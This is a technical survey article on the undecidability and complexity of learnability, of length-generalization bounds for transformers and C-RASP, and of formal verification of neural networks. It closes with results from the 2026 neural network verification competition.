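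We can write a program that lists and evaluates these rules without knowing whether M halts, because labelling the point n only requires running M for n steps. If another program could decide whether a class has finite VC dimension, we could give it this listing program and find out whether M halts. Sterkenburg notes that a program can minimize the training error over any of these classes, so the same reduction shows that no program can decide whether a class has a computable learner.

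The VC dimension equals the running time of M, so it can be enormous even if the class has a short description. No program that always halts can give even an upper bound that is correct whenever the dimension is finite. If one could, we could decide whether M halts by running it for that many steps, because if it had not halted by then, it never would.

Caro explains why Rice's theorem doesn't immediately give this result. The theorem concerns checkers that must handle all programs, including programs that sometimes fail to halt and so don't describe a class. Recognizing such programs is already undecidable. Caro's reduction works even if the checker receives only valid descriptions. Sterkenburg avoids the problem by fixing a list of valid rules and using an arbitrary program to select which of them belong to the class.

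That argument applies to any notion of learnability that holds for some of the resulting classes but not for others. Suppose the fixed list consists of the rules that label the whole numbers in one interval 1 and all others 0. Every class chosen from it then has VC dimension at most 2, so every such class is learnable in the ordinary PAC sense. But no program can decide which of these classes have a proper computable learner.

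The same construction works when a helpful teacher chooses the examples. The teaching dimension of a class is the number of examples the teacher needs, in the worst case, to single out one rule from all the others. For Caro's classes this number is finite exactly when M halts, so no program can decide in general whether a class can be taught with a bounded number of examples.

### Can a proof settle it?

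For any consistent theory F that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list, Caro constructs a class that is learnable although F can't prove it. Proof therefore has limits too, although it might settle learnability for a particular class even though no program can decide it for every class.

Each point n codes a pair of theorems of F. If one theorem in the pair is the negation of the other, the rules may label n either way. Otherwise, every rule labels n with 0. If F is consistent, no pair contains a statement and its negation, so the class contains only the rule that labels everything 0. Its VC dimension is then zero, so a learner needs no examples. If F is inconsistent, it proves every statement, so the rules may label infinitely many points either way and the VC dimension is infinite.

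The class is therefore learnable exactly when F is consistent, and F can prove this equivalence. If F could prove that the class is learnable, it could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. If F is ZFC, and ZFC is sound for arithmetic, then ZFC can't disprove that the class is learnable either, so the statement is independent of ZFC. It becomes provable if we add the consistency of ZFC as an axiom.

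Agarwal and colleagues hoped that requiring the learner to be a program would rule out independence results like the one for EMX. Caro's class shows that independence can still arise, but Sterkenburg points out that it can do so only for statements of arithmetic, and the continuum hypothesis is not one. The independence also depends on how we describe the class. If ZFC is consistent, Caro's class contains just one rule, and anyone given that rule directly could prove in one line that the class is learnable. But ZFC can't prove that Caro's longer description refers to the same class.

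### How undecidable is learnability?

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. The arithmetic hierarchy ranks them by the form needed to state them, which is a condition that a program can check, preceded by "there is" and "for all" over whole numbers. The more often the two must alternate, the higher the question's level. Whether a program halts is a Σ₁ question, because it has the form "there is a step at which the program halts". Whether it never halts is a Π₁ question, because it has the form "for all steps, the program has not halted".

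Finite VC dimension is a Σ₂ property of listable classes, because it holds exactly when there is a d such that, for every set of d points and every N, the first N rules in the list fail to produce some labelling of the points. A device that could answer halting questions could therefore confirm that the dimension is finite by testing d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, but if the dimension is infinite, this search never ends.

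Deciding whether a class has finite VC dimension is as hard as any question at Σ₂, so it can't be placed any lower. Sterkenburg gives a proof similar to an earlier one by Schaefer. Given a program p, we list the rules that label only finitely many points 1. Starting with an empty class, we add the next rule on the list each time we find another input on which p halts. The class has finite VC dimension exactly when p halts on only finitely many inputs, and deciding this is known to be as hard as any question at Σ₂. Sterkenburg also shows that deciding whether a class has a proper computable learner with a computable sample size is harder still, at Σ₃.

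In *PAC Learning, VC Dimension, and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, Calvert (2015) answers the same question for continuous inputs. The points are infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, which can represent real numbers, and each rule is the set of sequences that pass an infinite series of checks. A program can confirm that a sequence fails a check, but not that it passes them all, so even defining the label of a single point can require a "for all". Calvert proves that deciding ordinary PAC learnability is exactly as hard as the hardest questions at Σ₃, one level higher than for whole numbers.

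Calvert considers only programs that describe a valid class, so this does not count the difficulty of recognizing such programs. The classes include half-spaces and convex polygons with a fixed number of sides, both long known to be learnable. The high level reflects the difficulty of finding one method that works for every description, including those that encode questions about arbitrary programs.

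## Can a generalization bound exist but be uncomputable?

A generalization bound gives an amount of training that is enough for a learner to do well on new inputs. For a finite class of rules, the standard bound is a short formula that anyone can evaluate. When the new inputs may be longer than any in training, a bound can exist but be uncomputable. For some classes, including the languages that one idealized kind of two-layer transformer can recognize, training on all inputs up to some length is always enough, but no program can compute a sufficient length.

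### Finite classes and familiar data

Suppose a class H has finitely many rules and one of them is always right. A rule with error above ε fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most |H| such rules, so the probability that any of them fits the whole sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). This bound is at most δ when m is at least (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε. With that many examples, any learner that returns a rule fitting the whole sample will, with probability at least 1 − δ, return one with error at most ε.

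If each rule takes one million bits to write down, the class has at most 2^1,000,000 rules, and ln|H| is about 693,147. For an error of 1% and a failure probability of 0.1%, about 69 million examples are enough. Nearly all of these are needed because of the size of the class, and each additional bit adds about 69 more. Lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds only about 1,400.

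*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) applies this bound to transformers, the networks behind current language models. When the numbers in a transformer have fixed precision, its parameters can take only finitely many values, so the class is finite. A class of networks with a billion 16-bit parameters would need about 1.1 trillion examples for the same guarantee.

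The bound holds for every distribution and every method of finding the rule. Like every PAC guarantee, it assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples. The 1% is an average, so all the errors could fall on one rare kind of input. If training never includes some kind of input, the bound gives no information about it. For example, if two rules agree on every string of up to 100 symbols and disagree on every longer one, no number of examples with at most 100 symbols can show which rule is correct.

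### Learning in the limit

Length generalization is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers had some success with 60 digits. Beyond a certain point, more examples made little difference.

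In 1967, E. Mark Gold described a learner that eventually succeeds on a wide range of problems. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, adapt the idea to length generalization. Their learner receives every string up to some length N with its correct label, goes through a list of all the rules in the class, and returns the first one that fits. Only finitely many rules come before the true one, and each wrong one differs from it on some string. Once N is large enough to include these strings, the learner returns a correct rule and never changes its answer. This works for any class of programs that always halt, provided that a program can list them.

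The learner succeeds, but it may never be able to confirm that it has. Suppose each rule assigns the label 1 to only finitely many strings. Whatever data the learner has seen so far, the true rule might assign 1 to some longer string, so no amount of data is conclusive.

Chen and colleagues therefore give the learner a limit c on the complexity of the true rule, such as the length of its shortest description. Only finitely many rules are within this limit, so there is a smallest length N(c) such that any two different rules among them disagree on some string of at most that length. If the learner sees all strings up to this length, the simplest rule that fits must be correct. If it sees only shorter strings, two different rules within the limit can fit the same data, and any learner will be wrong about one of them.

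N(c) is therefore exactly the training length that the best possible learner needs. It exists for every c, but to know in advance how long the training strings must be, we need a program that takes c and outputs N(c) or a larger number.

### When a program can compute the length

Chen and colleagues prove that such a program exists exactly when another program can decide whether any two descriptions in the class give the same rule. Each program can be built from the other:

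- Suppose we can compute a sufficient length. To compare two descriptions, we take the larger of their complexities, compute the length for it, and run both rules on every string up to that length. If they agree on all of these strings, they agree everywhere.
- Suppose we can decide equivalence. To compute N(c), we go through every pair of descriptions with complexity at most c. Whenever two are not equivalent, we try longer and longer strings until the rules differ. N(c) is the greatest length this takes for any pair.

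In the second case, the search always ends because we start it only after learning that a difference exists. Without the equivalence test, we could search forever for a difference between two rules that are the same.

For finite automata, the required string length is computable. An automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among a fixed number of states, and accepts or rejects according to its final state. Chen and colleagues show that for automata with at most c states, where c is at least 2, strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough. In an automaton with no redundant states, a string of at most c − 1 symbols reaches any given state, and one more symbol follows any transition from it. At most c − 2 further symbols are then enough to tell any two states apart.

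With three states, the length is 4. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 binary strings of length 0 to 4, and their labels determine what the automaton does on every string. With 20 states, the length is 38, and there are about 550 billion strings to label.

For context-free grammars, the length N(c) is not computable. These grammars generate strings by repeatedly applying rewriting rules, and they can describe nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages. A program can check whether a grammar generates a particular string, but no program can decide in general whether two grammars generate the same strings. So N(c) exists for every c, but every computable function of c is smaller than N(c) for infinitely many c. The learner succeeds in the limit, like the proper learner in the previous section that has no computable sample size.

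Here too, undecidability leads to independence. If ZFC is sound for arithmetic, it proves no upper bound on N(c) once the complexity c is large enough, because otherwise a program could compute such bounds by listing the theorems of ZFC.

### A counting language for transformers

Today's AI systems do not learn automata or grammars. Researchers use C-RASP, a small language based on counting, to describe the tasks that transformers can perform. Yang and colleagues report an earlier theorem that transformers trained by an idealized procedure generalize to longer strings, in the limit, on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express. The theorem does not give a length at which this happens.

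A C-RASP formula is true or false at each position of a string. It can test which symbol is at that position, count the positions so far where another formula is true, and compare weighted sums of such counts with a constant. It can also combine these conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The formula accepts a string if it is true at the last position.

The formula #a > #b, for example, accepts strings with more a's than b's. Its depth is 1 because no count contains another. A formula of depth 2 can recognize properly nested brackets with at most four open at once. If a opens a bracket and b closes it, #a − #b must stay between 0 and 4 at every position and equal 0 at the end. The formula checks a condition at every position by counting the positions where the condition fails and requiring this count to be zero.

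Yang and colleagues prove that no computable length bound exists for C-RASP, even for formulas of depth 2. By the theorem of Chen and colleagues, they need only show that no program can decide whether two formulas are equivalent. Two formulas differ exactly when some string makes one true and the other false, and a third formula can express this condition. So it is enough to show that no program can decide whether a formula accepts at least one string.

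### From equations to strings

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients whose solutions must also be whole numbers. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no program can do this for every such equation.

Yang and colleagues turn each equation into a C-RASP formula that accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. They first break the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z. Each variable x becomes a symbol, and its value is the number of times that symbol occurs in the string, written #x. Constants and addition are easy, because a C-RASP formula can directly require #x = 5 or #x + #y = #z.

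Multiplication is harder because a formula cannot multiply two counts. The solution is to repeat a block of the right length. With capital letters as extra symbols, the string for 2 · 3 = 6 is:

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

(The spaces are only for readability.) It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The formula must ensure that every block of z's is as long as the block of x's. It can't count a single block directly, because its counts always start at the beginning of the string. The capital letters cancel the earlier blocks in these counts. At each Y, the numbers of z's and Z's so far must be equal. At each y, the z's must outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's, so the latest block of z's has the right length. Further conditions enforce the order of the symbols.

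The construction then joins the strings for the small equations, with a separator between them. The formula counts separators to determine which segment a symbol belongs to. If a variable occurs in several equations, the formula requires the same number of copies of it in each of their segments. A program that could decide whether a C-RASP formula accepts at least one string could therefore decide whether a Diophantine equation has a solution.

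Yang and colleagues also show how to reduce any deeper formula to depth 2. They add symbols that record, at each position, whether an inner formula is true, and a condition that checks these records. This changes which strings the formula accepts, but not whether it accepts any.

The equation x² = 61y² + 1 shows why the required length can be so large. Adding the condition #y > 0 to its formula excludes the trivial solution x = 1, y = 0, and the smallest remaining solution has x = 1,766,319,049. A string that encodes this solution needs x² copies of one symbol, which is more than 3 × 10^18. The formula rejects every shorter string, so a learner could see every string of up to a quintillion symbols and still not know whether the correct formula is this one or one that rejects everything. Some other equations have far larger smallest solutions, and no computable function of an equation's length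 limits how large they can be.

The theorem also applies to transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions. Inside attention, the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. These transformers recognize exactly the languages C-RASP can express, and the number of layers corresponds to the depth of the formula. So two layers are enough to rule out a computable length.

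### Why the earlier bounds still hold

Chen and colleagues found computable length bounds for parts of C-RASP. For a class of depth-1 formulas whose constants are at most T, strings of length proportional to T² are enough. For a class of two-layer formulas with K conditions in the first layer, the length is at most about T^(O(K)).

This second result doesn't conflict with the later theorem because it covers only some formulas of depth 2. In the first layer, these formulas can test only whether the share of one symbol so far exceeds a fixed fraction. The second layer takes a weighted sum of the shares of positions where these tests succeed and compares it with a threshold. The formulas can't test whether one count exceeds another by exactly 1, as the multiplication string requires, because one extra symbol hardly changes any share in a long string. Yang and colleagues prove that formulas of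 this kind can't even recognize brackets nested to a bounded depth.

Zachary Izzo, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee also found a computable bound for some two-layer transformers with unlimited precision. Their transformers process each position with functions that cannot change abruptly. According to Yang and colleagues, all known ways of turning C-RASP formulas into transformers need an abrupt change, such as rounding or a step function, apparently to test exact equality.

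### Fixed precision makes the length computable

Real computers also compute attention with a fixed number of bits. When a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long enough input, the weight on each position becomes so small that it rounds to zero. The transformer can then count only up to some limit. It can check whether a string contains at least five a's, but not whether an arbitrarily long string contains more a's than b's.

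Yang and colleagues show that these transformers match a fragment of C-RASP in which all coefficients and constants are non-negative. For this fragment, strings of length exponential in the size of the formula are enough. The proof replaces each count with statements about order. For instance, "at least three a's" becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, since a short binary number can stand for a very large count. But if the rewritten formula accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in its own size, and therefore at most exponential in the size of the original.

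Exponential length is also necessary in the worst case. With p bits of precision, a one-layer transformer can accept exactly the strings that contain at least 2^p a's. For p = 32, it rejects every string with fewer than about 4.3 billion symbols, so no string shorter than that distinguishes it from a transformer that rejects everything. The problem is therefore computable under fixed precision, but intractable.

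An exponential length suggests a doubly exponential number of examples, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang et al., 2026) reduces this to a singly exponential number, both for this fragment and for C-RASP formulas of depth 1. It shows that any two formulas that differ do so on some string with a short compressed description, such as "a million a's, then one b". The learner therefore needs only the strings with short descriptions, although some of them are still exponentially long.

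To prove this, they translate a formula into an automaton with counters, which accepts a string only if all its counters end at zero. They take a successful run, cut out all its loops, and put back a small selection of them, each repeated as often as needed to return the counters to zero. The resulting string consists of a few short pieces, some repeated many times, so it compresses well.

This analysis may explain why transformers fail at parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's. They don't generalize to longer strings even when the number of a's is at most 50, although C-RASP can express this bounded version. A formula for an even number of a's up to 2k has to list k + 1 cases, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Checking for more than k a's takes a formula with about log k symbols, so the bound is polynomial in k. In the experiments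 by Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalized almost perfectly on counting and failed on bounded parity. These results fit the theory but don't confirm it, because an exponential upper bound doesn't prove that bounded parity needs that many examples.

### A few long strings or many short ones

These bounds assume the learner sees every string up to some length or every string with a short description. Henry and colleagues study the more realistic case of a random sample and ask how the number of examples trades off against their length.

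They compare a trained fixed-precision transformer with a correct one by building an automaton that reads a string and detects whether the two ever disagree. This automaton never returns to a state it has left, so it can change state at most some fixed number C of times. If the two transformers agree on all strings up to length C, they agree on every string.

If the alphabet has s symbols, each new symbol in a random string moves the automaton to a new state with probability at least 1/s until it reaches a final state. Suppose s is 4 and C is 10. In the worst case, only about one in a million strings of length 10 takes the automaton through all ten changes, so almost every example is uninformative. At length 40, at least half of the strings do. Making the strings four times as long can therefore reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about half a million. If the training strings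 are long enough and the error on them is below ε, the error on random strings of any greater length is below 3ε.

Henry and colleagues tested these predictions on ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent. One task was to detect whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared. They kept only the runs that fitted all the training data. In the main comparison, they tested on strings five times as long as the training strings. More complex tasks needed longer training strings and more examples, and longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of examples needed, as predicted. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bounds suggest.

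The bounds do not give usable numbers for real systems. One of the two formulas for C includes the number of values the computer can represent, raised to the power d + 1, where d is the dimension of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and d = 64, this term is about 2^1040. The other formula avoids this term but grows steeply with the size of the alphabet, and a language model's alphabet has tens of thousands of tokens.

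### From ideal learners to real training

Chen and colleagues assume a learner with unlimited computing power that always finds the simplest rule fitting the data. Even for automata, finding the smallest one that fits is NP-hard. Nobody has shown that gradient descent finds the simplest rule in general.

The impossibility theorem still applies to gradient descent, because if two rules agree on all the training strings, no training method can tell from those strings which one is correct. But the theorem concerns the worst case among all rules of a given size, and the rules used in its proof encode equations. It doesn't show that any task people care about needs long training strings.

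The positive results carry over less well. Yang and colleagues note that transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols may work on strings of up to 150, and in other experiments those trained on up to 40 may work on up to 500, but performance always declines eventually. They suggest that the strings needed for perfect generalization may be too long to use in training. This explanation is plausible for tasks that need large formulas, such as bounded parity, but weaker for simple tasks, where an ideal learner would need only short strings. If a transformer has fitted those short strings and still fails on longer ones, the more likely cause is that the transformer learned a more complicated rule than necessary.

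Any deployed system also has a maximum input length. Zetzsche and colleagues show that if only strings up to length n matter, a program can translate any C-RASP formula into the fixed-precision fragment in time polynomial in n. A program can then decide whether two formulas agree on all these strings, at worst by trying each one. But with two symbols and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about 2 × 10^301 strings.

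## Can a trained network be checked against a specification?

Checking two formulas on every string up to a given length is one case of the verification problem. In this problem, we have a trained network, a region of inputs and a set of allowed outputs, and we ask whether every input in the region produces an allowed output. We know all the weights, so we don't have to infer anything from examples. But the region usually contains far too many inputs to try one by one.

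For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and the only allowed output might be "stop sign". This property is called local robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe tasks with other specifications in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One requires a network in a database system to give a larger estimate for a larger input, and another requires a neural controller to keep a simulated quadrotor stable.

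Verifiers usually search for an input in the region that produces a forbidden output. Finding one disproves the property, but guaranteeing the property requires a proof that no such input exists.

### Two units and four cases

A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. We can call it "on" in the first case and "off" in the second. Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. It has two units, ReLU(x + y) and ReLU(x − y), and its output is their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 2.5. There are four cases:

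- Both units are on. The output is (x + y) + (x − y) = 2x, which is at most 2.
- Only the first is on. The output is x + y, which is at most 2.
- Only the second is on. The output is x − y, which is at most 2.
- Both are off. The output is 0.

These cases cover all the inputs, so the property holds. Within each case, the output is a linear function and the inputs form a region with flat sides, so linear programming can quickly find the largest output, even with thousands of inputs.

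The problem is the number of cases. A network with n units has 2^n on-off patterns, and all of them can occur if each unit depends on a different input. With 300 units, there are about 2 × 10^90 patterns.

A network with one layer and few inputs has fewer cases. With two inputs, each unit switches along a straight line, and 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions. But adding layers can make the number exponential again, even with a single input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two peaks, made of four straight pieces, and applying it k times gives 2^k pieces. A network with 50 layers of two units each can therefore have about 10^15 pieces.

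A cleverer method might avoid going through the cases for some networks, but probably not for all, because we can turn logic puzzles into verification problems. Suppose a puzzle has several true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". We give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), writing a for A's input and so on. For this clause we add the unit ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this unit is 0 exactly when they satisfy the clause. For each variable we also add a term such as a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 only if a is 0 or 1. The network's output is the sum of all these terms. None of them can be negative, so the output is 0 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

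These puzzles are a standard NP-complete problem. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. For ReLU networks, the short proof is a violating input, and finding a violation is NP-complete. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that showing there is no violation is coNP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that finding a violation remains NP-complete even if no layer has more than four units.

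### Smooth activations and Tarski's question

Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) instead of ReLU. These networks can't be split into finitely many linear cases, and nobody knows whether exact verification is decidable for them. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that this question is equivalent to an old open problem posed by Alfred Tarski. Tarski found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built only from addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical terms, including "for all" and "there is". He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements can also include e^x.

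The difficulty is recognizing when two expressions are equal. A program can compute both to more and more digits and will eventually detect any difference, but no finite number of matching digits proves that they are equal.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that the algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof. The conjecture states that if none of n complex numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For instance, the numbers 1 and iπ have the exponentials e and −1, so the conjecture implies that no such equation connects e and π. If true, the conjecture would rule out the unexpected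 equalities that a program could not recognize.

Both questions still appear to be open. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) described the existence of Tarski's algorithm as a conjecture, and *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026) still treated Schanuel's conjecture as unproved.

Engineers can avoid Tarski's question by accepting a small tolerance. Bournez and colleagues consider a verifier that must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and must report none if every output stays more than 2δ away. Either answer is acceptable in between, so the verifier never has to test for exact equality. With this tolerance, the problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even if no layer has more than six units.

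### Feeding the output back in

So far, the network has run only once. A controller runs repeatedly, and its later inputs depend on its earlier outputs. To study this, Bournez and colleagues take a ReLU network with four inputs, four outputs and at most four units per layer, and use each output as the next input. They ask whether any starting point in one box ever reaches another, forbidden box. The answer depends on how the question limits the number of steps:

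- If the limit is in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols to write, the problem is NP-complete.
- If the limit is in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. (NEXP, also written NEXPTIME, is like NP except that the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.) Ten more binary digits allow about a thousand times as many steps, so the run that proves a violation can be far longer than the question.
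- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

The undecidability proof turns any Turing machine into such a network. A Turing machine has a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape of symbols, which it reads and changes one cell at a time. The network stores the part of the tape on each side of the machine's current position as a single number, using a method that Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1991. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 in base 4, and each 1 becomes the digit 3.

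For example, the tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Numbers whose first base-4 digit is 3 are at least 3/4, and those whose first digit is 1 are at most 1/2. This gap lets ReLU units separate the two cases even though their output can't jump from one value to another. To remove the first symbol, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the digit, which leaves 0.4375, the code for 0, 1. To add a symbol, it adds the digit and divides by 4. Ordinary binary would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number but would stand for different tapes.

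Most numbers in a box do not encode a tape, and a starting point that encodes no tape might reach the forbidden box by accident. The network therefore uses one of its four numbers as a flag, which rises above zero and stays there if the simulation reads a digit other than 1 or 3. The forbidden box includes only states in which the flag is zero.

One of these networks simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape. So the problem is undecidable even for a single network with fixed weights, if the starting point can vary.

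The proof requires exact numbers of unlimited length. Each tape cell takes two bits, so a 64-bit number can hold at most 32 cells. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with fixed precision is a finite automaton. A network whose state is four 64-bit numbers has 2^256 possible states, or about 10^77. A verifier could in principle run the network from each state until a state repeats, so the problem becomes decidable again, although intractable.

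### Transformers and inputs of any length

A transformer can receive strings of any length, which makes verification harder even if it runs only once. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which take in a whole string and accept or reject it. They ask whether a given encoder accepts at least one string, because checking many specifications reduces to this question. For example, if an encoder should accept a file only when a valid value follows every key, a violation is an accepted file in which some key has no valid value.

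The table combines their results with those of Bergsträßer and colleagues. Hardmax attention divides its weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score, while unique hard attention always picks one of them, either the first or the last.

| Transformer | Precision | Input length | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardmax encoder | unlimited | limit given in unary | NP-complete |
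| Hardmax encoder | unlimited | limit given in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Encoder with fixed-width numbers | fixed | any | decidable, at least NEXPTIME-hard |
| Unique hard attention | fixed or unlimited | any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Hardmax encoder | grows with the logarithm of the length, or unlimited | any | undecidable |

If the strings have a maximum length, a program can try them all, so the problem is decidable for any transformer that a computer can run. The difference between NP and NEXPTIME again comes only from how the limit is written.

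Without a limit on input length, checking the hardmax encoder is undecidable because the encoder can keep track of positions in arbitrarily long strings. The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must be laid in rows of length 1, 2, 3 and so on so that neighbouring tiles match. No program can solve this puzzle in general. The input string lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder receives each position's number i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. These sums (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on) mark where the rows end, so attention can use them to compare each tile with its neighbour in the previous row. Numbering n positions takes about log n bits, so this weaker precision is enough for undecidability, as it was for C-RASP.

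An encoder with fixed-width numbers, such as a quantized model, has only finitely many position codes. Sälzer and colleagues explain that this has an effect similar to limiting the input length. If the codes repeat at regular intervals, as they often do in practice, the problem is in NEXPTIME. They also prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the encoder can use any position codes that fit the fixed width.

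Unique hard attention is harder to verify than this, even with fixed precision. Each position can ignore everything after it and pick the last match before it, however long the string is. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that a transformer of size roughly N can check the record of a computation that uses 2^N memory cells. The record puts an N-bit address before each cell's content, so attention can match each cell with the same cell one step earlier and check that the change follows the rules. Verifying these transformers is therefore at least as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory exponential in the size of the question.

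The shortest accepted string can be extremely long. If N is 10, the memory has 1,024 cells and can be in 2^1024 states, or about 10^308. A computation that counts through all of them has a record at least that long, and a small transformer can accept only that record. Still, any transformer of this kind is equivalent to a finite automaton of at most doubly exponential size, so the problem is decidable.

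### Chains of thought and external memory

A language model adds each token it generates to its own input, so its transcript can serve as memory. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Earlier work had shown the same for transformers with a separate encoder and decoder. Sälzer and colleagues leave those models out of their study because it is easy to see that almost every verification question about them is undecidable.

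The model can simulate a Turing machine in its chain of thought by writing down, for each step, the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Before the next step, the model needs the symbol at the machine's current location on the tape. Attention can find the location by comparing the number of moves to the right with the number to the left, then look up the most recent earlier step at that location and read the symbol written there.

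This construction assumes that the transcript can grow without limit and that attention can pick out a single step, however many there are. The precision needed to number the steps again grows with the logarithm of the transcript's length. A real model has a limited context window. With 50,000 possible tokens and a window of one million, there are about 10^4,700,000 possible contexts. If the model always produces its most likely token, its output must eventually stop or start repeating. Whether it stops is therefore decidable in principle, although no computer could go through all the contexts.

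External memory makes the simulation much simpler. An agent loop is a program that repeatedly runs a model and carries out the commands in its output, such as reading or writing a file. The files can serve as the tape, and the model only has to follow the finite table of instructions. At each step it receives the current state and symbol and returns the new state, the new symbol and the direction to move, so it needs neither a long context nor high precision.

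The undecidability results require unlimited storage and a model that never makes a mistake. If the model made one random error per million steps on average, a simulation of ten million steps would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running without an error. A real agent's storage is also finite. The results therefore apply to an idealized agent. For a real agent whose loop is deterministic and closed to outside input, the same questions are decidable in principle but usually intractable.

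### Bound propagation

The complexity results describe the hardest networks of each kind. In practice, most verifiers first try a fast method that is sound but not complete, meaning that it never approves a network that violates the specification but may fail to approve one that satisfies it.

The simplest such method is to pass intervals through the network. In our example with two units, x + y and x − y are each at most 2, so the output is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the limit of 2.5, because it allows for both units reaching 2 at once, which would require y to be both 1 and −1.

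Linear bound propagation also tracks how each unit depends on the inputs. For any s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most s/2 + 1. The output is therefore at most (x + y)/2 + 1 + (x − y)/2 + 1, which simplifies to x + 2 and is at most 3. This bound is tighter, but the verifier still has to return "unknown".

We then split the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. If the first unit is off, the output is at most 2, whether the second unit is on or off. If the first unit is on, the bound is still 3, so we split again on whether the second unit is on, and in both cases the output is at most 2. This proves the property with three cases instead of four. In larger networks, one good bound can prove the property for a huge number of on-off patterns.

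For ReLU networks, branch and bound is complete given unlimited time, because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as on or off. With a time limit, it may return "unknown".

### What current tools can verify

The leading tools in the 2026 competition combined linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning written mostly by prompting an AI.

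The organizers of some tasks deliberately removed easy cases, so these totals don't show how often verification would succeed on ordinary problems. A separate test by one of the competition's organizers gives a better indication. For each of six image classifiers, the organizer took 10,000 images and checked whether any small change to the image could lead to a wrong answer. With 1,000 seconds for each image, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 questions. On the hardest network, 14% of the questions timed out.

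The answer to many of the settled questions was no. One network classified 84% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels would not cause a misclassification. The developers had trained all six networks to make such proofs easier, so ordinary networks would probably do worse.

Most networks in the competition had between a few thousand and a few million parameters. An aircraft collision-avoidance network, for example, had 13,000 parameters and five inputs. The largest, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers in one task had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification feasible. Today's large language models have many billions of parameters, so their complete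 verification is far beyond these tools, even for simple numerical properties.

Practical tools can also work on problems that are undecidable in general. Jiang and colleagues translate C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good verification tools. This lets them check, for instance, whether two programs accept the same strings. Their tool took at most 300 seconds on each test case, all of which were small programs from the research literature.

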